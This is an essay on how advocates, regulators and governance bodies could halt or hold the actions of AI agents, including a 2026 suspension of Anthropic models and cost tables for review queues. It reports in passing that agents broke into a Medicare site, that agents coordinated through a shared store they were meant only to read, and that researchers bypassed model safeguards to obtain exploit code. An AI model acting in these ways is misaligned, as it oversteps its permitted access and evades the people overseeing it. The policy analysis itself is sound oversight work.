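An advocate who hears about an agent while it is still running has to find somebody who can stop it. An agent consists of a model, which generates instructions, and a program that carries them out using tools such as email or a payment system. The two often run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt the agent.

| Where the halt happens | What it leaves untouched | Who usually controls it |
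|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions the model has already issued | The developer |
| The program's connections to tools | The program, which may try again or use another tool | The deployer |
| The server running the program | The model, and anyone's ability to restart the program elsewhere | The deployer or a cloud company |
| The servers running the model | The program, with requests to its tools already on their way | The developer |
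| The processors | Processors that companies already have, because export controls cover only buying them | A chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere | A utility or data centre |

None of these ways to stop an agent can recall an email or reverse a payment, and cutting the power may also destroy the records that show what happened. The Hugging Face attack revealed a seventh place to intervene, a shared store of software components. The agents were communicating through this store, which they were supposed to read but not change, so closing it might have stopped them from working together.

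No law that Perez surveyed provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. EU law can also give the duty to act to the wrong company. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties, although the original developer may still be running the model.

Where the agent is stopped also determines who else loses the service. Suppose Ruth's charity wants to stop the benefits office's agent from cancelling her prescriptions. Halting the model could cut off all of the developer's customers, including hospitals, while blocking the agent's connection to the prescription service would affect only one office. But that office, which is the charity's opponent, controls the connection. The charity would need either an order that binds the office or a checkpoint that the office was required to install before it switched the agent on.

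If advocates can directly stop an agent, a fraudster or a business rival could do the same by pretending to be the charity. Perez therefore wants the system to verify both who sent a stop command and whether that person had the authority to send it. He also wants this check to run separately from the agent, so that the agent can't decide whether to obey.

### Whose evidence counts

Developers lose money if a regulator stops their product, so Perez wants regulators to rely less on developers' reports and give more weight to deployers, such as hospitals and banks, which see how a system behaves in ordinary use. He proposes three changes to EU law:

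- Deployers could read the developer's records of how it tested the system.
- They would report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer at the same time, whereas now they must tell the developer first.
- If a deployer produced credible evidence that a system might need stopping, the regulator would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

He also wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models, dispute the developer's safety findings and get answers from the regulator. The EU already has a scientific panel that can raise an alert about a general-purpose model, but the panel can't demand access to the model itself and has to rely on the European Commission to do that.

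These changes would help a bank more than they would help Ruth. Her charity doesn't deploy the system, and the office that does is content with it. An evaluator might know how the model performs in hundreds of tests and never think to ask about people who leave their post in a drawer. The simplest remedy would be to give recognised advocates the same right to a reasoned decision. The British rules on super-complaints already do something similar for online platforms, and their limits on who can complain, and how often, would keep complaints from overwhelming the regulator.

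Employees are another possible source of information. California and Connecticut protect a frontier developer's safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Stopping an old woman's payments is not a catastrophe under these laws, so an engineer who noticed that a model was closing the wrong cases might have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law.

Perez would let a regulator order cloud companies and others to interrupt a particular agent's activity when serious harm is imminent. The order would have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, and say what must happen before the agent can restart. It would expire after a short period unless the regulator showed again that it was necessary, and anyone affected could ask for a prompt review. An advocate would need to be able to request such an order, and to be heard when the company asked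 for it to be lifted, but she would not need the power to issue one.

### A fast stop in June 2026

The US government has shown that it can stop a model quickly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which went with fewer safeguards to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

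Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that finding. The government never published its own evidence, so outsiders couldn't compare the two accounts.

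Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

By Anthropic's count, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, and none of them had a representative in the talks. People whose computers an attacker might have broken into with the model's help had no representative either, although the government was presumably acting with them in mind. Anthropic argued for restoring access, but its interests differed from its users'. The new filter blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, and a company whose main product is off the market may accept that drawback sooner than the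 programmers would.

An advocate for users might have asked the government to let existing customers finish urgent work, or to accept a temporary filter while it studied the report. She might have lost on both points. But under the kind of order Perez proposes, officials would have had to explain after a few days why the whole model had to remain unavailable. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in law.

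### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Someone inside a developer, or with rights over it, would hear about a problem long before an outside charity did. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and American state attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the public. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. It needed to satisfy the elected attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

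Either attorney general could have gone to court over OpenAI's restructuring. California's, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court because his office had secured concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of critics, counts 20 concessions to the two states. It describes the result as still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. This roughly matches Ayres and Braithwaite's expectation that a third party able to sue would get most of what it gets by negotiating.

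Several concessions concern who can stop the company:

- The non-profit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, according to Mondaq.
- A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) says that directors deciding safety and security issues may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board can stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
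- Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two of the non-profit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

The last condition mattered because the two boards then had the same members, except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chaired the committee. A committee can hardly act as an outside check on a business that most of its members also run. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is arguably a counterexample, although he returned within days.

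A power over releases also would not have covered either of the incidents described above, because the agent that broke into the Medicare site was internal and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The critics' statement describes a wider right to approve safety and security decisions, which might cover internal testing if the committee hears about the tests in time.

Outsiders can't easily tell how the committee uses its power, because a release it stopped might look the same as one that managers chose to postpone. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stronger security controls. Perez describes this as the company's decision and doesn't mention the committee.

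### Trustees, evaluators and auditors

Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors after consulting it. The trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board and has used that power, for example to appoint Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. It can't order the company to withdraw a model. It would have to persuade directors to do so or replace them, and either would take too long to stop an agent that finishes its task in a minute. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

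In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish what they find. Anthropic promised to do this and OpenAI followed. Perez points out that the promise is voluntary and the evaluators' rights would depend on a contract with the company. Evaluators couldn't stop anything themselves, but they might help more with the problem of notice than the other arrangements. An evaluator who read OpenAI's security records in mid-August could have told Services Australia about the breach four weeks before OpenAI's own email did, if her contract had let her publish at once. If the company had 60 days to comment first, she would have been slower than the email.

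The White House Accord, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed later that month, recommends four layers of control at each company: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord has no stop provision, but Perez quotes a passage suggesting that lawmakers might eventually make these steps law.

| Who might act for outsiders | Who chooses them | What they can stop | Known use |
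|---|---|---|---|
| The two attorneys general | State voters | The 2025 restructuring, if a court had agreed | Won 20 concessions |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The non-profit's board | The release of a product | Hard to tell from outside |
| Anthropic's trust | The existing trustees, after consulting the company | Nothing directly, but it can elect most of the board | Has appointed directors |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on their contract with the company | Nothing, but they can publish | Promised in September 2026 |
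| Outside auditors under the accord | Probably the company | Nothing | Recommended in September 2026 |

Only the attorneys general hold their positions independently of the company, but Australians can't vote for them, and they have many other duties. OpenAI had to deal with them because it was reorganising. A developer that isn't a charity and doesn't want to reorganise may never need their agreement.

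All five are also supposed to look after the public or humanity in general. That is useful against a model that could help somebody attack a power station, but less useful to 80 people with dementia, whose losses a safety committee might reasonably consider too small to discuss. Those people would still need their own advocate, and the committee or the evaluators could help most by giving her information and taking her calls.

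### When to hold an action

An advocate who can't watch an agent all day could have the right to hold certain actions until somebody has checked them. Suppose a company that runs care homes uses an agent to tidy up its computer systems, and the agent is about to delete an old database. There is a 5% chance that the database contains the only full record of residents' medicines, in which case deleting it would do £1 million of harm. Waiting a day for a check would cost £20,000, because staff can't use the new system until the old one is gone.

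A simple rule is to hold an action if its expected harm is greater than the expected cost of holding it wrongly. If a deletion has a 5% chance of causing £1,000,000 of harm, its expected harm is £50,000. If holding a harmless deletion costs £20,000, the expected cost of a wrongful hold is 95% of that, or £19,000. The advocate should therefore hold the deletion, even though it is probably harmless.

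In general, let *p* be the chance of harm, *H* the size of that harm and *C* the loss from a wrongful hold. The rule is to hold when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/(*H* + *C*). Here that threshold is about 2%, which is low because *H* is 50 times *C*.

The rule's outcome depends heavily on who supplies the numbers. If the agent's developer estimates the chance of harm at 1% instead of 5%, the expected harm falls to £10,000, the expected cost of a wrongful hold rises to £19,800, and the deletion goes ahead. A company that dislikes delays has a reason to underestimate the harm. The law could reduce this problem by requiring a hold for certain actions, such as deleting medical records, regardless of the estimate.

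The calculation also assumes that the person checking will spot the problem. If she catches only 30% of harmful deletions, the hold prevents £15,000 of expected harm but costs £19,000. With these numbers, she has to catch at least 38% for the hold to be worth its cost. An advocate who can't access the database and has a hundred other files to read may not manage that.

Comparing the losses in pounds also hides who bears them. A delay costs the company money, but a mistake harms the resident who gets the wrong medicine. Someone who thinks the company should bear more of the risk because it chose to use the agent would hold the action even when the two sums were about equal.

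### Two hundred flags and twenty reviews

Suppose the company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and its software flags 2% of them, or 200, as possibly harmful. The residents' advocate can review 20 a day. If every flagged action has to wait for her, the queue grows by 180 a day. After ten days 1,800 actions are waiting, and clearing them would take her another 90 days even if the software flagged nothing new. The company would reasonably say that the delay amounted to a veto.

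To compare the alternatives, assume that all 200 flagged actions resemble the deletion, so about ten would each do £1 million of harm and the rest would do none. Assume also that the advocate makes no mistakes and that each hold lasts a day.

| Design | Harmful actions stopped | Cost of wrongful holds | Remaining harm | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No holds | 0 | £0 | £10 million | £10 million |
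| Hold all 200, check 20 at random, then release the rest | 1 | £3.8 million | £9 million | £12.8 million |
| Hold and check a random sample of 20 | 1 | £380,000 | £9 million | £9.38 million |
| Hold and check only the riskiest 20, if they include 6 harmful ones | 6 | £280,000 | £4 million | £4.28 million |
| Hold all 200 and check every one | 10 | £3.8 million | £0 | £3.8 million, plus nine more advocates |

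Holding every action and checking only a tenth of them is worse than doing nothing. The 180 unchecked actions wait a day and then go ahead, which delays the company's work without protecting anyone. This could easily happen, because requiring a pause costs a government less than paying someone to check actions during it. An automatic hold makes more sense if the people affected get a message during the pause and can object themselves. For residents with dementia, the message would have to go to their families or the advocate.

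A random sample prevents little harm directly, but it shows how often the agent gets things wrong. Over 50 days the advocate would check 1,000 flagged actions and find about 50 harmful ones. If 40 of those deleted medical records, she could ask a regulator or court to stop the agent from deleting any. The company also couldn't predict which actions she would check.

Narrowing the trigger works best for a single advocate with little time, as long as the software can tell which actions are riskiest, which it may not be able to do. The agent that broke into the Medicare site was looking for health statistics on a health statistics website, and a filter might have passed that as an ordinary search. An AI reviewer could sort all 200 actions in seconds, but it might miss the same problems as the agent. A safer trigger is whether anyone could undo the action. Perez similarly suggests that the law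 could delay the final effect of certain actions, for instance by keeping deleted files recoverable or holding a payment before it settles. If the care homes could restore the database for 30 days after the deletion, nobody would have to hold the deletion.

With these invented numbers, employing nine more advocates is the cheapest design. They would save about £480,000 a day compared with checking only the riskiest 20, far more than their wages. Real flagged actions would usually involve much smaller harms, and people who understand both care homes and AI agents may be hard to find. But the limit of 20 reviews is partly a budget decision, and the company that benefits from the agent's speed could help pay for the checks.

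### Time limits and compensation

Any hold needs a time limit, and the law has to specify what happens when it expires. Most actions should go ahead after 24 hours unless the advocate gives reasons for extending the hold. A longer hold should need independent approval. If the action can't be undone and the person it affects can't object, it should stay blocked when the time runs out. For example, if the advocate is ill on the day an agent tries to close Ruth's case and end her tenancy, the case should stay open until a person has looked at it.

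Some actions shouldn't wait. An agent that orders insulin for a resident or shuts a leaking gas valve may do more harm by pausing than by making a mistake. Perez would make exceptions where delay is dangerous.

Compensation is more difficult. English judges who grant a temporary order normally make the applicant promise to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Requiring the same promise for holds on AI agents would stop most advocates from acting. If each held action has a 5% chance of causing harm, 19 holds in 20 will turn out to have been unnecessary, even though it was right to require them. An advocate who had to pay £20,000 for each unnecessary hold would owe £380,000 for every 20 holds, which would bankrupt a small charity.

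A fund could pay for wrongful holds instead. If the company checked only the riskiest 20 actions each day, the 14 wrongful holds would cost £280,000. A levy of £28 on each of the agent's 10,000 actions would cover this, but that is a lot for an agent that mostly files documents, so the levy would have to vary with the risk. The fund needn't pay everyone. The care-home company could treat a one-day delay as a normal cost of using an agent, like having an accountant check its books. A supplier who couldn't pay her staff because the advocate had held the agent's payment has a much better claim, since she didn't choose to use the agent and had no say in the hold.

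The advocate should pay only if she acts dishonestly, for example by holding a company's payments until it makes a donation. She should not have to pay for carelessness, because a large bill would probably close the charity and leave the residents with no advocate. If she keeps holding actions without reading the files, the regulator should take away her power to hold them and give it to somebody else.
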